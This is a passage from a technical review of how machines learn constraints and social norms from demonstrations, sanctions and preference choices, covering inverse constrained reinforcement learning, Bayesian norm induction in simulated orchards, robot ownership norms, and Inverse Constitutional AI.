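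Scobee and Sastry assume that the demonstrator takes better trajectories more often, and never takes a forbidden one. If C is the set of forbidden state-action pairs, an allowed trajectory ξ has the probability

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)

where R(ξ) is its total reward and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the trajectories that C allows. The recordings fix the top of this fraction. As long as C forbids none of them, a new ban can make them more probable only by reducing Z(C). The best single ban is therefore the one that removes the trajectories the demonstrator would otherwise have been most likely to take.

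Suppose customers can reach the till in two steps through the staff area, four steps around it, or seven steps along the back wall. Each step has a reward of −1. With no bans, customers would choose these routes 88, 12 and 0.6 per cent of the time. Now suppose five customers all take the four-step route. A ban on the staff area makes each of these trips about eight times as probable, and all five together about 34,000 times as probable. A ban on the back wall makes the five trips together only 3 per cent more probable, because customers would rarely take that route even without a ban.

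However, banning something unseen never makes the recordings less probable. If the learner has already banned the staff area, banning the back wall as well raises the likelihood by another 28 per cent. Without a further restriction, the best-scoring set of constraints therefore forbids everything that is not in the recordings. To avoid this solution, which they consider trivial, Scobee and Sastry use an algorithm that adds one ban at a time, starting with the best. It stops when the next ban would reduce the relative entropy between the recorded and predicted behaviour by no more than a fixed threshold. In the shop, banning the staff area reduces it by 2.08 and banning the back wall by only 0.05, so with their threshold of 0.1 the algorithm bans the staff area and leaves the back wall open. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same choice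 as a trade-off between the probability of the demonstrations and the size of the constraint set.

They tested the algorithm on a 9 × 9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations of a journey from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The forbidden cells, action and kind of terrain it inferred were all correct. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent making that journey would rarely move that way even if allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints matched the recorded behaviour closely, but many were false.

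In a second test, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle of the room but also marked three cells that were free. Scobee and Sastry had first learned the reward function from people crossing the same room without the obstacle, so any habits people already had counted as part of the goal. Without such a baseline, the algorithm can mistake a preference for a ban. If customers like to walk past the flowers and the reward function counts only steps, it may infer that the direct route is forbidden.

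The missed diagonal reflects a general weakness of the approach, because a detour reveals only bans on actions that the goal makes attractive. Customers walking to the till, for example, rarely have a reason to climb the shelves, so their paths reveal little about whether climbing is banned. More varied goals can help. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a method that looks for one constraint shared by several tasks with different rewards. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) lets the learner choose the start and end points of the next demonstration to make it as informative as possible. On the 9 × 9 grid, such a learner could request a demonstration ending in the top-left corner.

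The 2019 method also can infer a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so a single customer who cuts through the staff area prevents the learner from inferring that the area is off limits. The formula is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome.

### Constraints in larger problems

A list of forbidden pairs is impractical for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same likelihood but represents the constraint as a function with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network. Methods of this kind train a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint, then adjust the constraint to rule out what the policy does and the demonstrator doesn't. They repeat both steps until the policy behaves like the demonstrator.

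Researchers have applied such methods to increasingly complex movement. For instance, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) presents a method that learns collision-avoidance constraints for a quadcopter and a swimming robot. But when a constraint is represented by a network's parameters, people cannot read it as a rule.

The learned constraint also may not be the one the demonstrator had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that these methods recover the states from which failure is inevitable, whereas the rule concerns only failure itself. Suppose the rule forbids hitting a wall. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. A careful driver is never closer than that at that speed, so the learner will forbid being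 within 25 metres of the wall at 20 m/s. From a lorry that brakes half as hard, it would learn a limit of 50 metres at the same speed. Each constraint is correct for its vehicle but combines the rule with the vehicle's braking ability, so someone who wants the rule alone has to separate the two.

### Learning a logic program

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, combine constraint inference with inductive logic programming, which searches for readable rules that accept a set of positive examples and reject a set of negative ones. The positive examples come from recorded behaviour. Constraint inference provides the negative examples, because recordings of people breaking the rules are rare and can be dangerous to collect.

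The method works in rounds. It first computes how an agent would pursue the goal without any rules. It then finds the action that this agent is most likely to take and that no demonstrator took, and adds it to the negative examples. The rule learner produces a logic program that fits all the examples so far. Finally, the method removes from the MDP every action that the program forbids, and starts the next round. Because one rule can cover many states, the method needs fewer rounds than one that bans a single state-action pair at a time.

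Baert (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, describes the first round for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and must never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks this takes at least seven moves, but an agent that ignores the size rule needs only five. It moves the smallest disk to the middle peg, puts the medium one on top of it, moves the largest to the right-hand peg, and then adds the other two.

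The first negative example is the third of these moves, which is itself harmless because it takes the largest disk to an empty peg. The agent had already broken the rule when it put the medium disk on the small one, so the rule learner has to infer what was wrong from the step after the violation. It can do this because the demonstrators never move from a position with a larger disk on a smaller one.

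Baert and colleagues report that the method found a compact program both for this puzzle and for simulated road junctions, where drivers had to obey traffic lights or give way to the right. They then gave the learned rules to a reinforcement learning agent, which learned faster and broke no norms during or after training. The method also infers the goal from the recordings, assigning a reward of 1 for reaching any state where one ended.

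For each environment, someone still has to write the background knowledge, limit which rules the learner can consider, and translate states and actions into logical statements. The negative examples are also guesses. If the demonstrators just happened not to take an acceptable action, it may be wrongly treated as a negative example, and the learner may extend that mistake to many other states. A person who reads the learned rules might notice this.

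The learned rules are hard constraints, and Deane and Ray (*Symplex*, 2025) object that such rules cannot give way when later demonstrations conflict with them. Their system also learns logical rules for a traffic simulator, but it penalises violations instead of ruling them out. It first learned that a car must stay on the road and must not enter a junction on red. They then added recordings from a larger map with a pothole in the road. The car would be stuck if both the pothole and the ground beside the road were off limits, but with penalties it leaves the road, drives round the pothole and returns.

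This treats rules more like norms, since the car can break one for a good reason. But the system prioritises newer rules by giving them larger penalties. That was correct here because the system had learned about the road first. If it had learned about the pothole first, the road rule would have had the larger penalty, and the car would have driven through the pothole.

### Treating everything unseen as forbidden

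Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, take a much simpler approach. Unlike the earlier Tufts algorithms, which Scheutz also worked on, the new method does not search for formulas. For each state s and task t, it records obligations O(a, s, t) and permissions P(a, s, t) according to three rules:

- If the demonstrators have taken only one action in a state, that action is obligatory there.
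- If they have taken several, each of these is permitted and none is obligatory.
- Every other action is forbidden, unless the learner receives instructions or evidence to the contrary.

For example, if the first shopper turns left at the entrance of a supermarket to fetch a basket, the learner records that turning left is obligatory. When a second shopper turns right and reaches the baskets by another route, the learner deletes the obligation and records that both turns are permitted. Every step along each route remains obligatory. Ordinary reinforcement learning then only has to find out which turn is better.

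They tested this in a simulated supermarket, a grid of 19 by 23 positions, with 12 programs that detect violations such as shoplifting, bumping into people and taking more than one cart. The first task was to fetch a basket from anywhere in the shop. They generated 1,000 demonstrations with an agent they had trained by reinforcement learning. Of the 437 positions, 88 were inaccessible or were the goal. In 278 of the remaining 349 (80 per cent), the learner found an obligatory action, so it had nothing left to decide.

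An agent restricted to the obligatory and permitted actions fetched the basket nearly every time from the first episodes of training. An agent without these restrictions needed about 1,500 episodes to become comparably reliable. Scheutz and Little also ran maximum-entropy IRL, which took about 50 hours. A more efficient implementation could probably run much faster, since a few hundred positions is a small problem for this algorithm. IRL recovered a reward of 1,000 for reaching the basket and a penalty of 1 for each step. Scheutz and Little mention no penalty for violations, so IRL seems to have recovered the goal but not the norms.

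The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is less favourable than it looks, because the demonstrator had needed 2,500 episodes of training. It learned the norms by receiving a penalty of 50 for each violation that the detectors reported, so someone had already written the norms as programs. In the full shopping task, an agent trained this way could commit more than 50 violations per episode early in its training. Human shoppers would not need this training because they already have the relevant experience, but the experiment did not include any human demonstrators.

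A better comparison would be with behaviour cloning, which copies what the demonstrator did in each state, but Scheutz and Little leave this to future work. Their method does the same thing as cloning in the 278 positions with an obligatory action, so the two could differ only in the positions with a choice.

The third rule is also the trivial solution that Scobee and Sastry set out to avoid. Applied to the three routes to the till, it forbids the back wall as well as the staff area. Scheutz and Little call their learner "maximally conservative" and accept that a supposed obligation may just be the best action in that state. In this experiment most of the supposed obligations are probably of this kind, since a single trained agent usually settles on one way of crossing an open floor. If going north first and going west first are equally short and the agent always goes north first, the learner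 records a duty to go north. Recordings of other shoppers would correct this, but more recordings of the same agent won't.

A false duty can cause harm even though it only makes the learner copy someone who behaved well. In the basket task, a state contains only the learner's position, so the learner is still obliged to go north and forbidden to wait when another customer is standing in the next square to the north.

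The method also assumes that every action succeeds. If the floor is slippery and the learner slides into a square that no demonstrator visited, all its actions there are forbidden, including the ones that lead back. Scheutz and Little suggest the learner could try actions until it reaches a familiar square, consult a general-purpose AI model, or fall back on more general obligations.

A second algorithm looks for these general obligations. It finds the places that trajectories have in common and checks which propositions changed between one such place and the next. From two full shopping trips with different lists, it inferred that a shopper must at some point have a basket, have something in it, have paid and be at the exit. These obligations are sensible and much easier to read than 278 separate duties, but they are also the steps of the plan that Scheutz and Little had given the demonstrator,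 which was to fetch a basket, collect the items, pay and leave. Only paying is clearly a norm. The rules about collisions, personal space and carts are missing because respecting them does not change any proposition.

### How permitted steps can add up to a violation

Scheutz and Little say that a learner restricted to obligatory and permitted actions cannot violate any norm, as long as its actions always succeed. This is not true of norms that depend on the past, unless the state records the relevant history.

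Suppose a cheese counter offers free samples, and the norm is one per customer. The state records only where a customer is and what she is holding. An obedient customer arrives with empty hands, takes a sample, eats it at the counter and walks on. She is in the same state before taking the sample and after eating it, so the learner records that taking a sample and walking on are both permitted in that state. An agent that gets a reward for each sample can then stay at the counter and keep taking them. It breaks the norm from the second sample on, even though an obedient customer took each of its actions in the same state.

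The supermarket simulation also has norms of this kind. One forbids standing near the exit for too long, and another forbids leaving a cart unattended for too long. If the learner has permission to step back and forth between two squares by the exit, it can block the exit without taking a forbidden step.

The same freedom to combine steps is also an advantage. If one demonstrator takes a good route to the baskets and a poor one to the checkout, and another does the opposite, the learner can combine the two good routes and do better than either demonstrator. But it can't tell when a combination is safe, because it discards the order in which the demonstrators acted.

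As with the care robot, someone could add the missing fact ("has had a sample") to the state if they knew it mattered. *ILCL* (2025) instead learns constraints in temporal logic. It searches for formulas with a genetic algorithm like the one the Tufts group used in 2017, without restricting them to fixed templates. At the cheese counter, it would have to find G (take → X G ¬take), which means that anyone who takes a sample never takes another.

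## Learning the norms a group shares

A customer at the cheese counter who never takes a second sample may be obeying a norm, or she may not like the cheese much. Watching her for longer doesn't show which, since her tastes stay the same. But customers differ in what they like, so if thirty of them stop at one sample, a shared norm is a better explanation than all thirty disliking the cheese.

Bayes' theorem shows how much the other people add. Suppose a newcomer to a village sees people walk past ripe apples on a neighbour's land without picking any. She gives the norm "don't pick apples on other people's land" a prior probability of 0.05. If the norm holds, a passer-by leaves the apples alone with probability 0.9, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.2. Each act of restraint multiplies the odds of the norm by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so after three of them the odds are

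(0.05/0.95) × 4.5³ = 4.8

which is a probability of 0.83.

Now suppose that one villager in ten dislikes apples and would leave them alone with probability 0.9 even without a norm. If the newcomer sees the same person walk past three times, the probability of the norm is only 0.32, and watching that person longer can never raise it above 0.35. If she sees three different people walk past, the probability is 0.66, and with six it is 0.99.

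Watching a group helps rule out private reasons for restraint, but not reasons that everyone shares. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the apples on this land are sour and the whole village knows it, observing restraint in three different people gives 0.32 again, and observing it in a hundred still gives less than 0.35.

### Norm-augmented Markov games

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built artificial agents that reason in this way. The agents act in a norm-augmented Markov game, which is a Markov game (an MDP with several agents, each with its own reward function) with norms added. A norm is a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 0 if the agent has complied and 1 if it has not. It can therefore depend on the past, but unlike the Tufts violation cost, it does not measure degrees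 of violation.

Each agent has beliefs about which norms practically everyone follows, and it loses reward for breaking a norm that it believes in:

R′ = R − Σ P(ν) · C(ν) · ν(h)

Here R is the agent's own reward, P(ν) is the probability the agent assigns to norm ν, C(ν) is the penalty for breaking that norm, and ν(h) is 1 if the agent's history h breaks the norm.

The agents live in a simulated orchard, where they gain 1 for each apple and lose 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster near other apples and more slowly as the river gets polluted, but agents can clean the river. Some areas are marked as one agent's territory, and each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

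A prohibition forbids an action with a certain result, such as moving onto a square with apples in another agent's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a result to achieve and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30 per cent polluted, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Another obligation requires farmers to pay their cleaner in apples within 30 steps.

An agent normally plans to collect apples, counting a penalty of 1 for breaking a prohibition, which cancels the value of an apple. When an obligation is triggered, the agent stops collecting and works towards the required result, still respecting the prohibitions. If several obligations are active, it handles them in the order they arose. It doesn't plan ahead for obligations, so a cleaner may wander far from the river just before the pollution reaches 30 per cent.

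An agent learns the group's norms by watching the others act and updating the probability of each candidate norm with Bayes' theorem. It assumes that the others choose an action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the value of that action to someone who plans under the candidate norm. Avoiding an action is evidence of a norm against it only when the action would otherwise have been attractive.

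The experiments used 68 candidate norms, each with a prior of 0.05. These can form about 3 × 10²⁰ different sets, so the learner uses a mean-field approximation, which updates each norm separately as if it were the only one, instead of comparing whole sets. It also assumes that the other agents know the norms for certain, so it doesn't have to work out what each of them believes.

As in constraint inference, the learner must also know what the others want. In these experiments an apple is worth 1 to every agent, so the learner doesn't have to account for different tastes. The experiments test learning from several informants at once, but they don't test the argument that restraint is informative when agents with different tastes share it.

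### What newcomers learned

In the first experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps while they followed two prohibitions and three obligations. Oldenburg and Tan ran each condition 13 times and counted a norm as learned once its probability reached 0.95. By the end, the newcomer had learned 83 per cent of the norms on average. They contrast the 300 steps with the millions that learners without a model of the world need, but their newcomer starts with a model of the orchard, knowledge of the others' desires, and a list of possible norms that includes the correct ones.

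Only 32 per cent of the norms the newcomer learned were real, down from 47 per cent a quarter of the way through, so watching for longer added false norms faster than true ones.

The learner inferred some false norms because certain situations never arose. The cleaner never let the river get more than 55 per cent polluted, so the learner sometimes concluded that nobody may move when pollution is above that level. An agent that believed this would stand still when the river most needed cleaning. Other false norms overlapped with real ones. A cleaner who sets off for the river at 30 per cent pollution also obeys a rule to clean it at 40 per cent, and the learner gives both rules full credit because it updates each one separately. Learning the second rule does no harm, since anyone who follows the first also follows the second.

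The newcomer also missed a real norm. It gave the farmer's duty to pay an average probability of only 0.4, probably because farmers had to chase their cleaner before they could pay and often failed. As in SlimChance, the learner treated a rule that was hard to follow as if it did not exist.

A second experiment measured how the norms affected the group. With all five norms, the agents' total reward kept rising and few apple fields dried out, whereas without them the number of dry fields rose quickly. The cleaning duty helped most. Bans on picking where apples were sparse made little difference, perhaps because the agents gave up about as many apples as the bans saved.

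### Turnover, and norms that start from nothing

The third experiment tested whether norms outlast the agents that hold them. It used six agents, two in each role, and whenever one died, a newcomer that didn't know the norms replaced it. Three experienced agents were present at the start, and each run lasted about three generations. A ban on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when agents lived for 600.

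One reason is that everyone follows a general prohibition, but a newborn cleaner has only one other cleaner to learn from. The way the agents handled uncertainty made this worse. Every 10 steps, each agent randomly chose which norms to follow, including each norm with the probability the agent currently gave it. If an agent gives the cleaning duty a probability of 0.5 and must include it in two more draws to finish the job, it finishes only a quarter of the time. If it gives up halfway to the river, the others see less evidence that the duty exists and become less likely to follow it themselves.

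In the last experiment, three learners started without any experienced agents. Each began with a belief of 0.05 in each of 68 candidate norms, so it tried out three or four at random. The others took this behaviour as evidence for those norms and became more likely to try them, which provided more evidence. Over 300 steps, the average belief in the most successful norms rose gradually, and then the geometric mean rose sharply. The geometric mean stays low if even one agent disagrees (for beliefs of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.65 and the geometric mean is 0.36), so its rise shows that all three had come to agree.

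Many of the norms the agents agreed on were useless. In 6 of the 13 runs, these included "if you are facing east, don't move". (The published table gives these figures as percentages, but they only make sense as fractions of 13.) A rule that egalitarians should clean the river emerged in 8 runs, as did a ban on moving when the river is very dirty. Oldenburg and Tan attribute the useless norms to agents obeying any norm they believe in, whether or not it benefits anyone.

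The agents' assumption that others know the norms also contributes. None of them does, so each mistakes the others' guesses for informed behaviour. The experiment shows that agents without norms can settle on some together. All three learners start with the same low belief in every possible norm, so it doesn't test whether groups with firmly opposed beliefs would converge.

### Sanctions as evidence

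None of these agents ever rebukes another. Three agents that all stand still when facing east share a habit, but nobody demands it of anyone, so it isn't a norm in Malle and colleagues' (2019) sense. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) raises the same problem for reward learning. Without further distinctions, an agent's reward function would not separate other people's personal preferences from the norms of their community.

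One way to tell them apart is by sanctions, which research on multi-agent systems (groups of interacting programs) has long used. *Norm mining, identification, and detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies from 2009 to 2024 on how an agent can identify a society's norms. Many of these studies look for norms in records of events, including sanctions.

Prohibitions are easier to find in this way than obligations. If a park keeper shouts at people just after they drop litter, the record includes the act that prompted the shouting. If a waiter shouts at customers who ordered, ate, paid and left, the problem is something they didn't do. The learner has to compare them with customers who weren't shouted at, and notice that those customers also tipped. One algorithm in the review finds obligations by association rule mining, a technique for finding events that regularly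 occur together. Since several rules may fit the record equally well, in some methods the learner then asks another agent which of them is the norm.

Cranefield, in *A Bayesian approach to learning norms from observation in multi-agent systems*, describes a method that combines evidence from sanctions with reasoning about the observed agents' goals. According to Alcaraz and colleagues, the Bayesian approach works even when agents regularly break the norm as well as follow it. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* identifies norms with the kind of sampling that Shah and colleagues used for task rules.

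A sanction can turn a violation into evidence for the norm. In the village, the probability of the norm was 0.83 after three people had walked past the apples. If a fourth picks one, it falls to 0.37. Suppose the owner would shout at the picker half of the time if there is a norm and 2 per cent of the time if there isn't. If he shouts, the probability rises from 0.37 to 0.94, and if he says nothing, it falls to 0.23. Sanctions also help distinguish a norm from a shared cause, such as sour apples, because sourness gives the owner no reason to shout at someone who picks one. When the apples might be sour, seeing the fourth villager pick one and get shouted at raises the probability of the norm from 0.32 to 0.88.

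However, the learner must be able to recognise a sanction, and it will see none if everybody complies. The owner may simply be bad-tempered, so the learner needs to see several people object, just as it needs to see several people refrain. Without sanctions, the review concludes, prohibitions are "fundamentally underdetermined from behavior alone".

The evidence behind these methods is limited. Of the 35 studies, 6 had no experiments and 13 used toy examples. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) described research on how norms are inferred as scarce, and Alcaraz and colleagues counted only one or two relevant papers a year after 2018.

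### Uncertainty about the norm and the context

A probability of 0.5 can mean that half the community accepts a norm, or that the learner has no evidence about it. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, distinguish these cases with Dempster-Shafer theory, which replaces a single probability with an interval. The lower end, called belief, is the share of the evidence that supports a statement. The upper end, called plausibility, is 1 minus the share that supports its negation. A learner with no evidence has the interval [0, 1], and one with plenty of evenly divided evidence has an interval close to [0.5, 0.5].

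Each norm states that an action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted in a certain context, and has its own interval. Each new piece of evidence narrows the interval by moving both ends towards 1 if it supports the norm and towards 0 if it doesn't. If each piece has a weight of 0.1, a first piece that supports the norm changes [0, 1] to [0.1, 1], and a second that doesn't changes it to [0.09, 0.9].

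They tested this with survey answers about what is permitted in a library and in a boardroom. Two simulated agents processed the answers as though walking from one room to the other. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in, while Agent 2 was unsure near the door and counted some of the evidence towards both rooms.

| Permitted action | People who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
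| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Drinking in the library | no data | 0 to 1 | 0.29 to 0.89 |
| Drinking in the boardroom | 72% | 0.44 to 0.81 | 0.44 to 0.81 |

Agent 2's intervals for talking are narrower than Agent 1's, but they don't contain the true figures. Agent 2 also gives an estimate for drinking in the library, for which there was no evidence. The width of an interval reflects how much evidence an agent has counted, but not whether that evidence was about the right room.

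An agent that mistakes one scene for another is more likely to get its prescriptions wrong than its prohibitions, because prescriptions tend to be more specific to one scene. When Malle, Rosen and colleagues asked people to list norms for eight everyday scenes, 70 of the 80 most common prescriptions applied to only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 most common prohibitions.

The test also had an advantage over real observation, because the survey asked people directly what was permitted. Sarathy and colleagues propose to treat behaviour like a survey answer, so that someone who is quiet in a library counts as endorsing a norm of quiet, but that person may be quiet because she is alone.

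### Ownership

Some norms depend on people's relationships to each other or to things. For instance, whether a robot may throw away a mug depends on who owns it. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, taught such norms to a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. The robot has to learn the rules and who owns what together, because it can't apply a rule about owned objects without knowing which objects have owners.

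The robot learns rules from corrections about particular objects. If people forbid it to pick up three blocks and allow it to pick up a fourth, it looks for a condition that covers the three but not the fourth, such as "owned by someone". People can also state a rule outright, and the robot narrows that rule if it conflicts with earlier examples.

It can also use known rules to infer whether an object has an owner. Suppose it has learned not to throw away owned objects, assigns a 30 per cent probability to a certain block having an owner, and is told not to throw the block away. If no other rule could explain this instruction, the block must have an owner. If the block is red and there is also a ban on throwing away red things, that ban explains the instruction and the probability stays at 30 per cent.

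An unexpected correction can therefore mean either an unknown rule or an unknown owner. Tan and colleagues had no principled way to choose between these explanations, so they used a heuristic. The robot looks for new rules only if more than 10 per cent of the corrections conflict with its current rules. Otherwise, it revises its beliefs about owners.

In simulations with 20 blocks and three people, the robot had to learn three rules: don't throw away anything owned, don't pick up one particular person's blocks, and don't collect red ones. When it knew all the owners and had a ruling on every block, the rules it learned were right 99.5 per cent of the time. With uncertain owners and rulings on only a quarter of the blocks, accuracy fell to 76 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for assuming that everything is allowed. When it learned while clearing the table, it made about 6.3 mistakes per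 20 blocks. A robot that learned nothing would have made 15 when throwing blocks away and 8.75 when collecting them.

An objection such as "No Baxter, that's mine!" is better evidence of a norm than silent restraint, because it contains both a demand and a reason. But the robot, Baxter, tends to believe what people tell it. In a demonstration, it refused to throw away one person's block at another's request, then threw it away when the second person claimed to be the only owner.

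### Divided communities and widely broken norms

All these methods become less reliable when the group doesn't share one set of norms. Suppose that 60 per cent of the villagers have a norm against picking other people's apples and the rest have none. Passers-by then leave the apples alone 62 per cent of the time. After 100 observations, a learner that assumes either everyone has the norm or nobody does will assign a probability of almost 1 to everyone having it. If only 50 per cent have the norm, that probability will be almost 0. With these numbers, the switch comes when about 54 per cent have the norm.

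The remedy is to let norms apply to groups. Oldenburg and Tan's candidate norms include duties that apply only to cleaners, which works because everyone can see who is a cleaner. If group membership isn't visible, the learner has to sort agents into groups by their behaviour. Alcaraz and colleagues warn that such groups may differ in their preferences or roles rather than their norms. People who never pick apples might be a religious community with a norm against it, or just people who don't like apples.

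Norms also change, and a group of learners can slow that change. The review notes that when many agents with similar learning methods join a society, they may copy one another's early behaviour and stop exploring. These newcomers would then keep an old norm going after the original members had dropped it.

Widespread violation is harder to handle, partly because it is unclear what the learner should conclude. Oldenburg and Tan define an agent's belief in a norm as its belief that everyone complies at least a certain share of the time, so a speed limit that most drivers exceed doesn't count as a norm. Yet drivers may still expect a fine, and passengers may object. A learner that sees only the traffic would infer a higher limit, just as it would mistake a bad practice shared by a whole group for the norm. A learner that also sees the fines and hears the passengers object could infer that the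 limit is lower and that most drivers break it.

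## Learning rules in ordinary language

Every learner described so far needs someone to supply a vocabulary, such as a set of propositions or a list of candidate norms, but a language model doesn't. It can read a record of events, propose a rule such as "don't leave with goods you haven't paid for", and judge whether other records comply. Nobody has to define "paid", and the model can apply the same rule to a shop, a market stall or a website.

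The drawback is that an English sentence has no exact truth conditions. Suppose a customer leaves with a trinket and a promise to pay on Friday. An LTL formula requires someone to decide beforehand whether that counts as paying, and the automaton then classifies every such case the same way. When the rule is in English, the model classifies each case as it comes up, and another model may classify it differently. The learner also can't calculate exactly how often a random agent would satisfy the rule, or whether one rule implies another. It can only have a model apply the sentence to recorded cases and count the results.

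### Inferring principles from choices between answers

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, learn from choices rather than conduct. Developers collect such choices by showing people two answers to the same prompt and recording which one they prefer. The method looks for a list of at most n principles, called a constitution, that lets a language model reproduce as many of the choices as possible. It has five steps:

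1. A language model sees one comparison at a time, including the person's choice, and suggests principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". A second prompt asks for bad qualities that the person might have been selecting.
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. The model applies each of these to every comparison, and votes for the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant".
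5. The program drops principles that are wrong more often than right, or that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of comparisons. It keeps the n principles with the largest surplus of right votes over wrong ones.

Much of the agreement depends on the last two steps. When Findeis and colleagues replaced them with a random selection, agreement on one set of invented choices fell from 86.7 to 51.7 per cent, about the level of chance.

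| Choices to reproduce | Agreement without principles | Agreement with learned principles |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tastes, such as cats over dogs | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Invented preferences for truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92.2% |
| The same preferences, reversed | 0% | 84.4% |
| People's choices in AlpacaEval, a public dataset | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| The same choices, reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |
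| Choices by people from one region in PRISM, another dataset | 58.3% | 77.2% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo applied the principles in the first three rows, and GPT-4o applied them in the others. Only the AlpacaEval tests used comparisons that the method had not learned from.

On people's actual choices in AlpacaEval, GPT-4o did slightly better without the principles. It already shares most of these preferences, so its agreement with people is little evidence that the principles explain anything. The reversed choices avoid this problem, but reversing each of GPT-4o's default choices gives 72.3 per cent agreement with them, so the instruction "choose the worse answer" might beat the learned list. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles can make a model contrary even where no principle applies.

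The invented tastes are a better test because reversing the default choices gives only 62.2 per cent on them. The principles carried information about cats and dogs, although that test had only 30 comparisons.

Findeis and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model on the same AlpacaEval data. With a few dozen training comparisons, it matched 38.5 per cent of the reversed choices, compared with 66.4 per cent for the learned principles. With 324 comparisons, the figures were 50.0 and 61.5 per cent. Written principles may therefore need less data than a reward model. But the reward model had only 400 million parameters and far less general knowledge than GPT-4o. Findeis and colleagues expect that a reward model with plenty of data could do better than their method.

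### Predicting a choice without explaining it

A principle can predict people's choices even if they didn't use it to choose. Suppose someone always prefers the more detailed answer, and in 90 of 100 comparisons the more detailed answer is also the longer one. "Choose the longer answer" then correctly predicts 90 of the choices, and only the other ten can show that it is the wrong explanation.

Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of selecting the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" on 5,115 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. The principle applied to 97 per cent of the comparisons and matched people's choices in 57 per cent of those. Probably few people meant to reward padding, but the finding is useful because a reward model trained on the same choices might learn to prefer padding too.

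Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, show that very different lists of principles can predict choices about equally well. They ran the method on the same PRISM data with two language models. The principles from DeepSeek v3.1 favoured answers that express understanding of the user's concern or stay in character. Those from GPT-4o-mini favoured answers that invite the user to say more or give practical advice about cash flow. On 400 new comparisons, DeepSeek's list reproduced 65.7 per cent of the choices and GPT-4o-mini's reproduced 66.0 per cent, a difference of about one comparison.

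Some principles were also too narrow to explain much. In one run on AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to about two of the 520 training comparisons and to none of the 128 test comparisons. Where the principles applied, their average accuracy fell from 88 per cent in training to 59 per cent in the test, which is overfitting. The original method's 10 per cent minimum would have removed most of these principles.

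A list of principles also doesn't specify what to do when they conflict. Clifford and colleagues took lists of 30 principles and compared several ways of combining them, across three datasets and six models. A language model that read the list and made its own choice matched 64.5 per cent of people's choices. A majority vote of the principles matched 60.7 per cent, and following the applicable principle with the best record matched 60.1 per cent. The language model and the majority vote agreed only 73.4 per cent of the time. The choice between weighing and ranking norms also arose with the Tufts planner, but its weights were written down, whereas nobody can see how the language model settles a conflict.

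Better wording helps somewhat. Clifford and colleagues discarded weak principles early and rewrote borderline ones using examples where those principles had failed. The majority vote then matched 64.6 per cent of choices, almost as many as the language model's 65.5 per cent, and the two agreed 78.4 per cent of the time.

Models also interpret individual principles differently. When two models both judged that one of the original principles applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2 per cent of the time. Repeated judgements by a single model agreed 80.5 per cent of the time, so part of the disagreement between models is noise and the rest is a difference in interpretation.

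This makes it harder to tell which of two lists is right. A learner could show someone a pair of answers on which the lists disagree, much as Roy and Huang's learner does with trajectories, but the disagreement might come from how the model read the lists that time.

Another approach is to ask people directly what drove their choice. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, have a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option, and condense these into about ten dimensions with named ends. One dimension for moral dilemmas runs from "public" to "private". The system then learns how much weight a person gives to each dimension. If θ is the list of weights and u is the difference between two options on each dimension, the probability of choosing the first option is

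1/(1 + exp(−θ·u))

After each choice, the person sees what the system has inferred from it and can correct mistakes. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on moral dilemmas with 450 people. Using the named dimensions improved predictions of new choices, and people's corrections improved the predictions further.

The result is a reward function with readable features. It can show that someone tends to favour privacy, but it doesn't contain a rule that reading another person's diary is forbidden.

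### From choices to conduct

A choice between two answers is in some ways easier to interpret than a demonstration. The record includes the rejected answer, so the learner doesn't have to guess what the person could have done instead. The person is also judging the answers, whereas a shopper follows norms while trying to buy something.

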